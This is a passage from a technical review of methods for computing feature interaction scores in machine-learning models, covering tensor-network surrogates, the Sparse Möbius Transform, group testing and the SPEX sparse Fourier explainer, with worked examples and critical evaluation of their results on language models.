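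If each outside feature is visible with probability p, its expected factor is (1 − p) · h_j + p · g_j. The Shapley interaction is again the average of a polynomial in p, this time of degree n − k, because every training point involves all the features. For pairs among 100 features, 50 quadrature points give the exact result. One pair takes about 100 multiplications for each combination of quadrature point, training point and background row, or about five million in total with 1,000 training points and one background row.

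The prediction must be a plain weighted sum of products. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process and the raw score of a support vector machine meet this condition, but a class label or a probability computed from that score does not. Unlike a tree, such a model gives almost every group of k features a non-zero score, so all C(n,k) scores have to be computed.

### Tensor networks

Most neural networks have none of these structures, but one can fit a surrogate model that has one. TN-SHAP, the method in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, uses a tensor network as the surrogate.

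The simplest kind is a chain. Each feature has two small matrices, one for "visible" and one for "masked". To compute v(T), we pick one matrix per feature, multiply them in order, and multiply the result by a fixed vector at each end to get a single number. The matrices are χ × χ, and their size χ, called the bond dimension, determines how much information passes along the chain. For 100 features and χ = 10, the chain has about 20,000 numbers to fit, while a full table of v would have 2^100 entries. A purely additive function needs only χ = 2.

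Averages over coalitions are easy to compute in this form. If each feature is visible with probability p, we replace its "visible" and "masked" matrices with their weighted average and multiply once. For each feature in S, we instead use the "visible" matrix minus the "masked" one. This gives the average derivative of S at that p, and averaging over p gives the Shapley interaction.

TN-SHAP recovers the sum of the derivatives for each coalition size by solving a small system of equations. For each group of k features out of n, it evaluates the surrogate 2^k · (n − k + 1) times, or 396 times for one pair among 100 features. Matrix differences and quadrature would reduce this to 50. Each evaluation takes time polynomial in χ. The surrogate may also apply a nonlinear function to each feature before combining them, which lets it fit curved effects. One surrogate can serve several nearby inputs.

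These scores are exact for the surrogate, not for the model it approximates. If the surrogate is within ε of the model on every coalition, a Shapley value can be off by up to 2ε, a pair's score by up to 4ε, and the score of a group of k features by up to 2^k · ε. With ε = 0.05, a pair with a true score of −0.1 could be scored as +0.1.

Testing on sampled coalitions also cannot establish ε, because ε is the worst error over all coalitions. In the extreme case of the hidden-coalition game, a surrogate can fit every sampled output perfectly and still miss the one that matters. The reported speed-ups of 25 to 1,000 times over KernelSHAP-IQ on tabular data "at comparable accuracy" therefore depend on how well the surrogate fits in each case. Fitting the surrogate also requires evaluating the original model, but the fitted surrogate can then be used for every group without further evaluations.

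For the Banzhaf index, a weaker condition is enough. The surrogate's mean squared error over all coalitions equals the sum of the squared errors of its Fourier coefficients. The squared errors of all the pair scores therefore add up to at most 16 times the mean squared error, which we can estimate from a random sample of new coalitions. The Shapley index has no equally simple check, because a few very small and very large coalitions have so much of the weight.

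### Tensor networks shaped like the input

A chain puts the features in some order, and the order affects how large χ must be. To see why, we can cut the chain in two and arrange the values of v in a matrix, with a row for each coalition of features in the first part and a column for each coalition in the second. The chain can represent v exactly only if χ is at least the rank of this matrix for every cut. The rank is at most 2 if the two parts don't interact, but it can be very large if they interact in many unrelated ways.

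*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) gives the tensor network the shape of the input graph, with one small array per node and a link for every edge. Splitting a ring into two arcs cuts two links, which together can carry a rank of χ² if each has dimension χ. Splitting a chain cuts only one link, so a chain that represents the same function generally needs matrices of size on the order of χ², or about 25 if χ is 5. A compact network exists only if the rank is low across every such cut. Strong interactions between distant parts of the graph violate this condition.

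On molecular data, Heidari and Rabusseau report a cosine similarity above 0.99 between their Shapley values and the exact ones, with as few as 50 model evaluations. By their count, SHAP-IQ and a sampling method for graphs needed 10 to 100 times as many. They could compare with exact values only on small graphs, because enumeration is infeasible for larger ones.

A cosine similarity of 0.99 also allows an error as large as 14% of the length of the whole vector of scores, and it is unaffected when all the scores are too large or too small by the same factor. This may be accurate enough to rank the most important atoms. Weak interactions are a harder test, because a surrogate can miss many of them and still reproduce the model's outputs well.

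## Can the few large interactions be found without listing all of them?

Sparse regression can find a few large interactions, but it requires listing every group of features up to the chosen order. Other methods avoid this list by assuming that only K Möbius coefficients are non-zero, with K far below 2^n, and choosing the masks so that the groups with non-zero coefficients can be identified from the outputs.

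### How many evaluations could be enough

Suppose a model has 100 features and 20 non-zero coefficients, each belonging to a group of at most three features. There are 166,751 such groups, so specifying which 20 have non-zero coefficients takes about 286 bits. In general, n features form at most about n^k groups of up to k features, and specifying K of those groups takes at most about K·k·log2(n) bits. If each evaluation supplied one bit, about K·k·log2(n) evaluations would be enough.

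An evaluation returns a number, which can carry more than one bit. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive a lower bound on the number of evaluations. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to K, each output lies between 0 and K², so it carries at most about 2·log2(K) + 1 bits. Any deterministic algorithm then needs at least on the order of K·k·log(n/k) / log(K) evaluations in the worst case.

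Most of these bits are needed to locate the coefficients. If we already knew the groups, K evaluations would be enough, one for each group. In the four-feature game, the groups are {1}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}, with outputs 1, 4 and 7. The first two outputs are the coefficients of their groups, and the third coefficient is 7 − 1 − 4 = 2.

### Sorting coefficients into bins

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) introduced the Sparse Möbius Transform in *Learning to Understand*, a year before *SPEX*. It works as follows.

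1. Choose b sets of features, called pools. Evaluate v on the 2^b coalitions that result from masking any combination of pools and leaving everything else visible.
2. Treat the pools as the players of a small game and compute its Möbius coefficients. As with merged features, each one is a sum of original coefficients, namely those of all groups that touch exactly the corresponding pools. These groups form a bin.
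3. Repeat the first two steps n times, each time with one more feature masked throughout. Groups that contain this feature drop out of the bin sums. If a bin holds only one non-zero coefficient a(S), its sum falls to zero for each feature in S and stays the same for the others, which reveals S.
4. Do all this again with other sets of pools. When a bin reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the bins that contain it in the other sets. Some of those bins will then hold only one coefficient, and the process continues.

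The last step is called peeling. Step 3 detects a bin with several coefficients because at least one feature belongs to some of its groups but not others. Masking that feature changes the sum without bringing it to zero, unless coefficients cancel.

For the four-feature game, let the first set of pools be {2} and {3}, and the second {1} and {4}. Four of the eight bins are empty. The others are:

| Pools | Pools touched | Coefficients in the bin | Sum | Sum with 1, 2, 3 or 4 also masked |
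|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2}, {3} | neither | a({1}) | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| {2}, {3} | both | a({2,3}) + a({1,2,3}) | 6 | 4, 0, 0, 6 |
| {1}, {4} | neither | a({2,3}) | 4 | 4, 0, 0, 4 |
| {1}, {4} | only {1} | a({1}) + a({1,2,3}) | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 3 |

The algorithm uses only the last two columns. In the first row, the sum is zero only when feature 1 is masked, so the bin holds a({1}) = 1. The third row gives a({2,3}) = 4 in the same way. In the last row, masking feature 2 lowers the sum from 3 to 1, so the bin must hold more than one coefficient. Subtracting a({1}) wherever feature 1 is visible leaves a sum of 2 without the extra masks, and sums of 0, 0, 0 and 2 with them. The remaining coefficient is therefore a({1,2,3}) = 2.

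This procedure uses 15 of the 16 coalitions, so it saves almost nothing here. It saves more on larger inputs, because the number of evaluations is the number of pool sets times 2^b · (n + 1). With three sets of pools, standard results on such decoding show that peeling usually succeeds once there are about 1.23 bins per coefficient. For 100 coefficients among 100 features, three sets of six pools give 192 bins and require 19,392 evaluations, or 32 minutes at 100 milliseconds each. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the evaluations can run in parallel.

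### Group testing

Masking one feature at a time is wasteful if every group is small, because most features don't belong to S and most of the n repetitions therefore leave the bin's sum unchanged. Masking a whole pool of features at once tests whether S contains any of them.

This is the problem of group testing, which Robert Dorfman described in 1943. To screen soldiers for syphilis with fewer tests, he proposed mixing blood samples from many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone whose blood is in the mixture. Here, the features in S correspond to the infected soldiers, and a bin sum that falls to zero corresponds to a positive test.

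Kang and colleagues give an example with six features, where S has only one member. The pools {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,5,6} and {1,3,5} are enough to identify it because each feature belongs to a different combination of pools. For groups of up to k features, the number of pools needed grows as k·log(n). If 40 pools are enough for triples among 100 features, the 19,392 evaluations above fall to 7,872.

Group testing also improves the pools that define the bins. With six single-feature pools, 83% of all triples among 100 features contain none of the six pooled features and end up in the same bin. If each pool instead has about 21 random features, about half of all triples contain at least one feature from a given pool, which spreads the triples much more evenly across the bins.

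### The guarantees and their conditions

Kang and colleagues prove two results, both for n going to infinity.

| | Any group size | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the non-zero coefficients | uniformly random among all 2^n groups | uniformly random among groups of up to k features |
| Limits | K at most on the order of 2^(n/3) | K polynomial in n, k growing no faster than n^0.409 |
| Evaluations | O(K·n) | O(K·k·log n) |
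| Running time | O(K·n²) | O(K) times a polynomial in n |

In both cases, the algorithm recovers every coefficient exactly with probability at least 1 − O(1/K). A failure rate of this size is unavoidable with three sets of pools, because two coefficients that share a pool in all three sets can't be separated. This happens to a given pair with probability about 1/K³, and there are about K²/2 pairs, so the probability that it happens to at least one pair is on the order of 1/K.

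The first result is of little use for explanations, because a uniformly random group contains about half of the features. The second is closer to what researchers expect of real models. Kang and colleagues extend it to noisy bin sums, provided all non-zero coefficients have the same known magnitude, though they say a lower bound on the magnitude is enough in practice.

In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 coefficients on groups of any size, the algorithm recovered every coefficient by evaluating 10^−294 percent of the coalitions, or on the order of 100,000. For small groups, some errors remained even at 1,000 features, perhaps because the group testing theory applies only to larger inputs. For the noisy case with 500 features, Kang and colleagues used 1,000 pools, twice the number of features, so the logarithmic saving had not appeared at that size.

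### How sparse are real models?

Kang and colleagues measured sparsity on three tasks small enough for full enumeration, with ten inputs each:

- breast cancer diagnosis with XGBoost and 20 features;
- sentiment analysis of film reviews with 17 to 19 words;
- multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences.

In all three, a few thousand terms were enough to bring the faithfulness R² close to 1, and small groups of features accounted for most of it. A few thousand is a small share of the roughly one million groups that 20 features can form, but far more than 2^(20/3), or about 100.

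These figures do not show that most Möbius coefficients are near zero. Kang and colleagues took the smallest groups first and fitted the coefficients by least squares, which shows that a low-order function can approximate v well. The Möbius coefficients of v itself can be very different from the fitted ones. Suppose v includes a parity of ten features with a Fourier coefficient of 0.01. The parity adds only 0.0001 to the variance of v, so leaving it out of the fit hardly changes R², but it contributes as much as 10.24 to some of the 1,024 Möbius coefficients it affects.

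Redundancy also produces many non-zero coefficients. If r different sentences state the same fact, v can be an OR of r features, which has 2^r − 1 non-zero Möbius coefficients, all +1 or −1, or 1,023 of them for ten sentences. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) uses a basis whose terms equal 1 when all features of a group are absent. In that basis, the same OR has only two non-zero coefficients.

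*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses AND and OR terms together to explain how KataGo, a strong Go program, evaluates a position, with ten of the stones as features. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible, although the fitting procedure was designed to make as many of them small as possible. Most of the large ones involved many stones, which contradicts the assumption that large interactions involve few features. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to KataGo's training positions, which have similar numbers of black and white stones, unlike many of the masked boards.

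Finally, the locations of real interactions are not independent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words with a strong pairwise interaction are likely to appear together in important triples. With the pools of 21 features described above, a pair and a triple that contains it share a bin in all three sets about 8% of the time, compared with 1 in 262,144 for two groups assigned to bins independently. They suggest that an algorithm could exploit such correlations, but theirs does not.

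### Choosing each evaluation from the earlier answers

An adaptive algorithm uses the outputs so far to choose the next mask, so it can skip parts of the search space that seem to be empty. It starts with v(N), the sum of all the coefficients. Masking a pool of features splits this sum into two parts, one for the groups that contain none of the pool's features and one for the groups that contain at least one. The algorithm drops all the groups in any part that sums to zero and splits the remaining parts again.

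The table shows this for the four-feature game, with one feature per pool.

| Coalition evaluated | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 7 | all coefficients add up to 7 |
| {1,2,3} | 7 | groups with feature 4 add up to 0 and are dropped |
| {2,3} | 4 | groups without 1 add up to 4, groups with 1 to 3 |
| {3} | 0 | of the groups without 1, only those with 2 remain |
| {2} | 0 | a({2,3}) = 4 |
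| {1,3} | 1 | groups with 1 but not 2 add up to 1, groups with both to 2 |
| {1} | 1 | a({1}) = 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | after subtracting a({1}), 0 is left for {1,2}, so a({1,2,3}) = 2 |

Eight evaluations are enough, half of the full table. The second one alone rules out eight of the 16 groups.

Wendler and colleagues built an earlier adaptive method that handles one feature at a time and needs at most nK − K·log2(K) + K evaluations. It is no more efficient when the groups are small. Erginbas and colleagues instead choose the pools by adaptive group testing. They divide the features into k parts and find each member of a group by repeatedly halving the part that contains it. This takes on the order of k·log(n/k) splits per coefficient, or K·k·log(n/k) evaluations in total, which is within a factor of log(K) of the lower bound. For 100 triples among 1,000 features, their method needs at most about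 3,300 evaluations, compared with at most about 99,000 for the older one.

Unlike the 2024 guarantees, this bound holds for any finite n and does not require random locations. However, the evaluations have to run one after another. A second version fixes the pools in advance and splits all remaining bins at once. It needs O(K·k²·log n) evaluations, but only O(k²·log n) rounds regardless of the number of coefficients.

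Both versions assume that the coefficients in a bin never add up to zero unless they are all zero. Erginbas and colleagues call this assumption weak because it holds with probability 1 if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. But an OR of two features violates it. Its coefficients are 1 for {1}, 1 for {2} and −1 for {1,2}. The coefficients of the groups that contain feature 1 add up to 0, so an algorithm that splits on feature 1 drops those groups and concludes that only feature 2 matters. This is a serious weakness for text that states the same fact twice. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do without the assumption.

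They tested the fully adaptive version on digital circuits and metabolic networks, not on machine learning models. The nine circuits had 243 to 3,719 components and up to 3,611 wires, each connecting at most 17 components. The nine metabolic networks had up to 1,877 compounds and at most 73 reactions, some of which involved more than 300 compounds. In both cases, v(T) is the number of wires or reactions that lie entirely within T, so each one has a Möbius coefficient of 1. These networks are a useful test of the search because they have the correlated structure that the 2024 theory excludes. However, the outputs are exact whole numbers and the coefficients can't cancel, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a language model.

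### Why noise grows with the size of the group

A Möbius coefficient a(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs without averaging them. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a(S) has standard deviation 2^(|S|/2) · σ. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, so its error shrinks as the number of evaluations grows. The table uses σ = 0.01 and, for the Fourier coefficient, 10,000 random evaluations. It includes only the error that comes from the outputs.

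| Size of the group | Error of the Möbius coefficient | Error of the Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 10.24 | 0.0001 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the two kinds of coefficient have different scales, but only the Möbius error grows with group size. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports similar growth in neural networks. When Gaussian noise was added to the inputs, the variance of the Möbius coefficients rose roughly exponentially with group size.

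Even a deterministic model has errors of this kind, because the many small coefficients that a sparse method treats as zero act as noise. Noise also affects the bins of the Sparse Möbius Transform. The sum for a bin that touches six pools combines 64 outputs, so its error is 8σ, compared with σ for a bin that touches none. The 2024 guarantee for noisy sums assumes the same noise level in every bin, so it doesn't account for this growth. Erginbas and colleagues leave noise in the adaptive algorithms to future work. Those algorithms must test whether each sum is exactly zero, and the fully adaptive version also subtracts coefficients it found earlier, so an early error carries over into later sums.

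Random masks combined with sparse regression do not solve the problem. An AND term is 1 when every feature in its group is visible and 0 otherwise. The terms for a group of ten features and for the same group without its last member therefore differ only on masks that show the other nine features and hide the last. If each feature is visible half the time, only one mask in 1,024 does this. Making features visible more often produces more such masks, up to a point, but Erginbas and colleagues show that it also makes the two terms harder to tell apart, because they agree on almost every mask.

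Kang and colleagues used the Sparse Möbius Transform to explain models on small inputs. For breast cancer diagnosis and film reviews of 17 to 38 words, its explanations were up to twice as faithful as Shapley and Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. They used the transform to find groups of interacting features, then refitted the coefficients by regression, which reduces noise in the coefficients but cannot recover a group that the transform missed. The Shapley and Banzhaf values scored only single features, so much of the gain may come from including any interactions. On the multiple-choice questions, where a single sentence usually contains the answer, the methods differed little in faithfulness.

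In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues write that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. They therefore search for large Fourier coefficients instead, using masks based on error-correcting codes.

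## How does sparse Fourier recovery explain language models with hundreds of inputs?

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, sorts coefficients into bins much as the Sparse Möbius Transform does, but each bin sum is an average of outputs with alternating signs. If every output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average of 2^b outputs has an error of σ/2^(b/2). With b = 8, the main setting in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the error is σ/16 in every bin, compared with 16σ in a Möbius bin that combines the same number of outputs.

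This works because parities are orthonormal, meaning that different parities are uncorrelated over all coalitions and the square of each is 1. Small errors in v therefore cause only small errors in the coefficients.

### The drawback of parities

As the four-feature game showed, a single AND of r features spreads over 2^r parities. If the AND has weight 1, each of its Fourier coefficients has size 1/2^r. An AND of ten features then has 1,024 coefficients of size about 0.001, and a search for large coefficients will miss them all.

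Kang and colleagues point out that AND interactions are easy to compute from the fitted parities. But the conversion multiplies the fitted coefficients, including their errors, by (−2)^|S|. In the game, F({1,2,3}) = −1/4 is one of the smallest coefficients. If we drop it, the remaining parities still explain 98.9% of the variance of v, but the Möbius coefficient of {1,2,3} falls from 2 to 0, and that of {2,3} rises from 4 to 5.

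### Folding coefficients into bins

SPEX starts by drawing b random pools of features, placing each feature in each pool with probability 1/2. For every subset of these pools, SPEX evaluates the coalition of features that lie in an odd number of the pools in the subset. This gives 2^b coalitions.

In v(T), the coefficient of a group S has the sign (−1)^|S∩T|. For these coalitions, the sign depends only on which pools contain an odd number of members of S. Groups with the same pattern of odd and even pools have the same sign in all 2^b outputs, so the outputs determine only the sum of their coefficients. Groups that share a pattern form a bin, and a small Fourier transform of the outputs gives the sum for every bin. This merging of coefficients is called aliasing in signal processing.

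SPEX identifies the groups in a bin by repeating the evaluations with certain features flipped, masking those that were visible and revealing those that were masked. Flipping a set of features reverses the sign of F(S) if the set contains an odd number of members of S, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If one coefficient dominates the bin, the sign changes of the bin sum show which features that coefficient involves.

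### One bin by hand

For the four-feature game, let the pools be {2,4} and {3,4}. Choosing neither, the first, the second or both gives the coalitions ∅, {2,4}, {3,4} and {2,3}. Feature 4 drops out of the last coalition because it is in both pools.

One bin holds the groups that have an odd number of members in each pool, which are {2,3}, {1,2,3}, {4} and {1,4}. Only the first two have non-zero coefficients, 5/4 and −1/4. The bin sum is the first output minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth, all divided by 4.

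| Flipped feature | Coalitions | Outputs | Bin sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅, {2,4}, {3,4}, {2,3} | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 |
| 1 | {1}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,2,3} | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 3/2 |
| 2 | {2}, {4}, {2,3,4}, {3} | 0, 0, 4, 0 | −1 |
| 3 | {3}, {2,3,4}, {4}, {2} | 0, 4, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 4 | {4}, {2}, {3}, {2,3,4} | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 |

The sum changes sign when we flip feature 2 or feature 3, but not when we flip 1 or 4. The dominant group is therefore {2,3}. To estimate its coefficient, we undo the sign changes and average the last four sums, which gives 9/8. The true value is 5/4, and the difference comes from {1,2,3}, which is in the same bin.

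Subtracting the estimate leaves −1/8 without a flip, and 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and −1/8 with the flips. The sign now changes when feature 1, 2 or 3 is flipped, which points to {1,2,3}. But SPEX accepts a group only if the sums closely match its sign pattern. The cosine similarity here is 0.87, below the default threshold of 0.9 in the pseudocode, so SPEX would need another set of pools to find {1,2,3}.

### Decoding despite noise

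Flipping each feature separately would take n repetitions. SPEX instead flips sets of features, which it takes from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The sender of a message adds check bits, each of which records whether a certain set of message bits contains an odd number of ones. The receiver can then reconstruct the message even if up to t bits arrive wrong.

In SPEX, the message is a string of n bits that marks the features in S. Each flipped set supplies one check bit, which is 1 if the bin sum changes sign. SPEX doesn't receive the message bits, so it fills in n zeros. These zeros are wrong in only |S| places, which is few because S is small, and the decoder corrects them as transmission errors. Kang and colleagues prove that this recovers S if |S| plus the number of wrong check bits is at most t.

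SPEX uses t = 5, so it can recover a group of three inputs with up to two wrong check bits, or a group of five with none. It can't recover larger groups because the zeros alone contain more than five errors. A bin sum near zero gives an unreliable check bit, so SPEX also tries other readings of the least certain bits.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of pools. When it decodes a group, it averages the estimates from the bins where it found the group and subtracts the result from the group's bin in all three sets. It then tries to decode the changed bins again, and stops when it finds nothing new. The *SPEX* paper calls this message passing. It works like peeling in the Sparse Möbius Transform, except that later rounds can also correct earlier estimates.

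Coefficients that SPEX has not yet found act as noise. If their squares add up to W, the random pools spread W over 256 bins, and the typical interference in a bin is √W/16. With 100 features there are 40 check bits. If the interference is half as large as the coefficient being decoded, about one check bit is wrong, and decoding usually succeeds. If they are equal, about six are wrong, and decoding usually fails. A text in which hundreds of words matter a little is therefore much harder to explain than one with a few decisive words.

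### The number of evaluations

The paper estimates the number of evaluations as 3 · 2^b · t · log2(n). The true count is somewhat higher because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and each set of pools also needs one run without flips. The table uses b = 8 and t = 5.

| n | Estimate | Evaluations used | With one flip per feature | Groups of up to five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,500 | 31,488 | 77,568 | 79 million |
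| 1,000 | 38,300 | 43,008 | 768,768 | 8.3 × 10^12 |

At 100 milliseconds each, the evaluations take 52 minutes for 100 features and 72 minutes for 1,000 if run one after another. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so the evaluations can run in parallel. The remaining computation grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Ten times as many features require only 37% more evaluations, but even small inputs require many. For inputs of up to 14 features, the planned number of evaluations exceeds 2^n, the total number of coalitions, so it would be simpler to evaluate every coalition.

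### Faithfulness

Kang and colleagues test SPEX on three tasks:

- sentiment analysis of 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, with words as features;
- HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features;
- DROP, where a question requires counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, with words as features.

The last two use 100 examples each and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The baselines include LIME, which fits a sparse linear model and gives more weight to masks that hide little. The faithfulness R² is computed on 10,000 new random masks per input. The last column of the table gives the result for the faithful Banzhaf index, which does best in each case among the indices that list every group.

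| Task | n | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP | Best enumerating index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 (pairs) |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 (pairs) |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 | – |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.23 | – |
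| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.72 (triples) |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 (pairs) |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

A negative R² means always predicting the average output would be more accurate. SHAP does badly here because its scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input, and because its fit gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, which are almost absent from the test. Banzhaf values are a fairer comparison because their fit uses the same kind of mask as the test. SPEX beats Banzhaf values in every row, though by only 0.04 on DROP with 256 to 511 words.

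On HotpotQA, the enumerating index is slightly better than SPEX wherever the table has both. The table has no results for the index above 63 features, but fitting only pairs would still have been feasible at those sizes. With 100 features, a regression on single features and pairs has 5,051 unknowns, and fitting it to SPEX's 31,488 evaluations would take about eight seconds at the computing speed assumed earlier. The experiments therefore don't show whether SPEX beats a simple fit of pairs for inputs of around 100 features. Kang and colleagues write that a LASSO over all small parities usually works better than the faithful indices, and that a refined SPEX would switch to it when the list of parities is short enough.

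The results for the longest reviews also need caution, because DistilBERT normally reads at most 512 tokens. Unless the experiments split the text in some way, most words in a 2,000-word review could not affect the output. In that case, DROP is the better evidence for inputs near 1,000 features, and SPEX's lead over Banzhaf values there is 0.07.

Surrogates fitted to reviews of 256 to 511 words had about 100 non-zero coefficients on average, and those fitted to DROP passages of the same length had 57. Most words therefore appear in no reported effect. This makes the explanation short, but some of the missing words may have coefficients too small for SPEX to decode.

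### Removal, human labels and running time

A second test measures how well the explanation identifies the most influential features. Kang and colleagues use the surrogate to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, then mask them and measure the actual change. On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as the second-order indices on sentiment and better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it did better than all the single-feature methods. They show these results only as curves.

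HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The researchers took the ten strongest interactions and averaged the share of labelled sentences in each. SPEX scored higher than the third-order faithful Banzhaf and faithful Shapley indices at every budget, and came close to its best score with relatively few evaluations. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences.

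The labels mark which sentences a person would need, but not which ones the model combines, so any pair of labelled sentences gets full credit even if the model uses the two independently. The test shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences in a long text, but it is weaker evidence that SPEX identifies the right interactions.

The running time of the indices that enumerate interactions rose steeply with the number of inputs, while that of SPEX stayed nearly flat. On DROP and HotpotQA, the Shapley-Taylor estimates did not finish within thirty minutes.

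### The trolley that is heading the other way

One case study uses a changed version of the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever can switch its direction but may cause physical strain. The model has to label the statement that you should not pull the lever as true or false. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

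SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the original puzzle from these words and gives the answer that fits it.

This reading is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't confirm it. The text has 47 words, and a typical mask hides about half of them, so the score mostly reflects how the model reacts to fragments of the text. A better test would be to reword the puzzle without these four words and see whether the model's accuracy rises.

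The paper reports a test of this kind for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that you haven't stretched. This is surprising because the sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The explanation correctly predicted the effect of the deletion, but the test covered only one prompt, and deleting a whole sentence can't confirm any particular interaction within it.

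### Random masks and the full text

Users usually want to know why a model responded as it did to the full text, but faithfulness measures accuracy on texts with about half the features missing. Nearly all of the 10,000 test masks keep between 30 and 70 features out of 100, or between 440 and 560 out of 1,000.

A surrogate can fit such masks closely and still be badly wrong about the full text. Let v(T) be 1 if feature 11 is visible, plus another 1 if features 1 to 10 are all visible. The second term is active in one mask out of 1,024, so a surrogate that contains only feature 11 has an R² of 0.996. For the full text, it predicts about 1, but the true output is 2.

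When the features are words, only about one random mask in 1,024 leaves a given ten-word sentence intact. If a model needs whole sentences to answer a question, SPEX's samples will therefore rarely include a case where it can answer. The problem is much smaller when the features are sentences, because about one mask in eight leaves a given set of three sentences fully visible.

FIxLIP reduces the problem by keeping each feature visible with a probability above 1/2. SPEX can't easily do the same because its bins depend on treating visible and masked features symmetrically. The removal test is somewhat reassuring because it masks only a few features, so its inputs stay closer to the full text. Users can run a similar check by comparing the surrogate with the model on a few hundred masks that hide only 5% or 10% of the words.

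### When sparsity fails

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the value function is not sparse. This can happen even with a simple model. If 1,000 words each add a similar amount to the output and don't interact, the model has 1,000 non-zero coefficients of similar size. Peeling needs about 1.23 bins per coefficient, so with three sets of 256 bins it can separate only about 620 coefficients. An ordinary linear regression on the same 43,008 evaluations would recover all the scores exactly.

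Two papers support the general assumption that a few interactions dominate. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which most interactions are negligible, one of which is that the model has no interactions above a certain order. It finds this sparsity in about a dozen language models, including LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs on masked inputs with little error.

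Neither result transfers directly to SPEX. The first concerns AND and OR terms, and a single AND of many features needs many parity terms to represent. A percentage is also hard to extrapolate, because 3% of all groups is 31 groups for 10 features but more than 31,000 for 20.

There is also no theorem on how many evaluations SPEX needs or how large its errors are. Kang and colleagues prove a result only for decoding a single bin and leave the rest of the theory to future work. SPEX adapts an algorithm that Li and colleagues published in 2014. The original version failed on every problem in the SPEX paper, and the 2014 analysis doesn't cover the changes that made it work. For now, a user has to judge each explanation by testing it on new masks.

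### Later assessments

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade SPEX on five levels of evidence. Yu co-wrote *SPEX*, so the review is not independent, but the grades are modest. SPEX gets "partial" for its basic fit to the task, for checks against expert knowledge, and for evidence across different settings. It gets "unaddressed" for whether different users would understand its output in the same way and whether its findings have led to successful new experiments. Sanchez and Yu add that interactions between words are hard for researchers to read, and that a flat list of human labels is a poor match for these interactions.

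Butler and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, tested SPEX with smaller budgets of 2 to 8 times n · log2(n) evaluations and compared it with a LASSO that scores only single features. SPEX was competitive in faithfulness only at the larger budgets. In the removal test, SPEX beat the LASSO on sentiment but not on HotpotQA, DROP or a set of captioned images, even with the largest budget. For 100 features, that budget is about 5,300 evaluations, a sixth of what SPEX uses at b = 8.

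These results qualify the claim in *SPEX* that the method often beats linear models even at b = 4, which takes 1,968 evaluations for 100 features. The two comparisons use different baselines, and the LASSO may be a stronger one than Banzhaf values or LIME. Still, SPEX seems to need tens of thousands of evaluations before it reliably improves on single-feature scores, a number Butler and colleagues consider prohibitive for large models.

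## Can a cheap proxy model reduce the number of evaluations?

At its main setting, SPEX takes 31,488 evaluations for 100 features. An approach that needs fewer evaluations is to run the model on a few thousand random masks, train a small proxy model to predict the outputs from the masks, and compute the proxy's interaction scores. The regressions described earlier also do this, with a weighted sum of groups as the proxy, but they need one unknown for every group. Boosted trees don't need the groups to be listed in advance, because training selects them.

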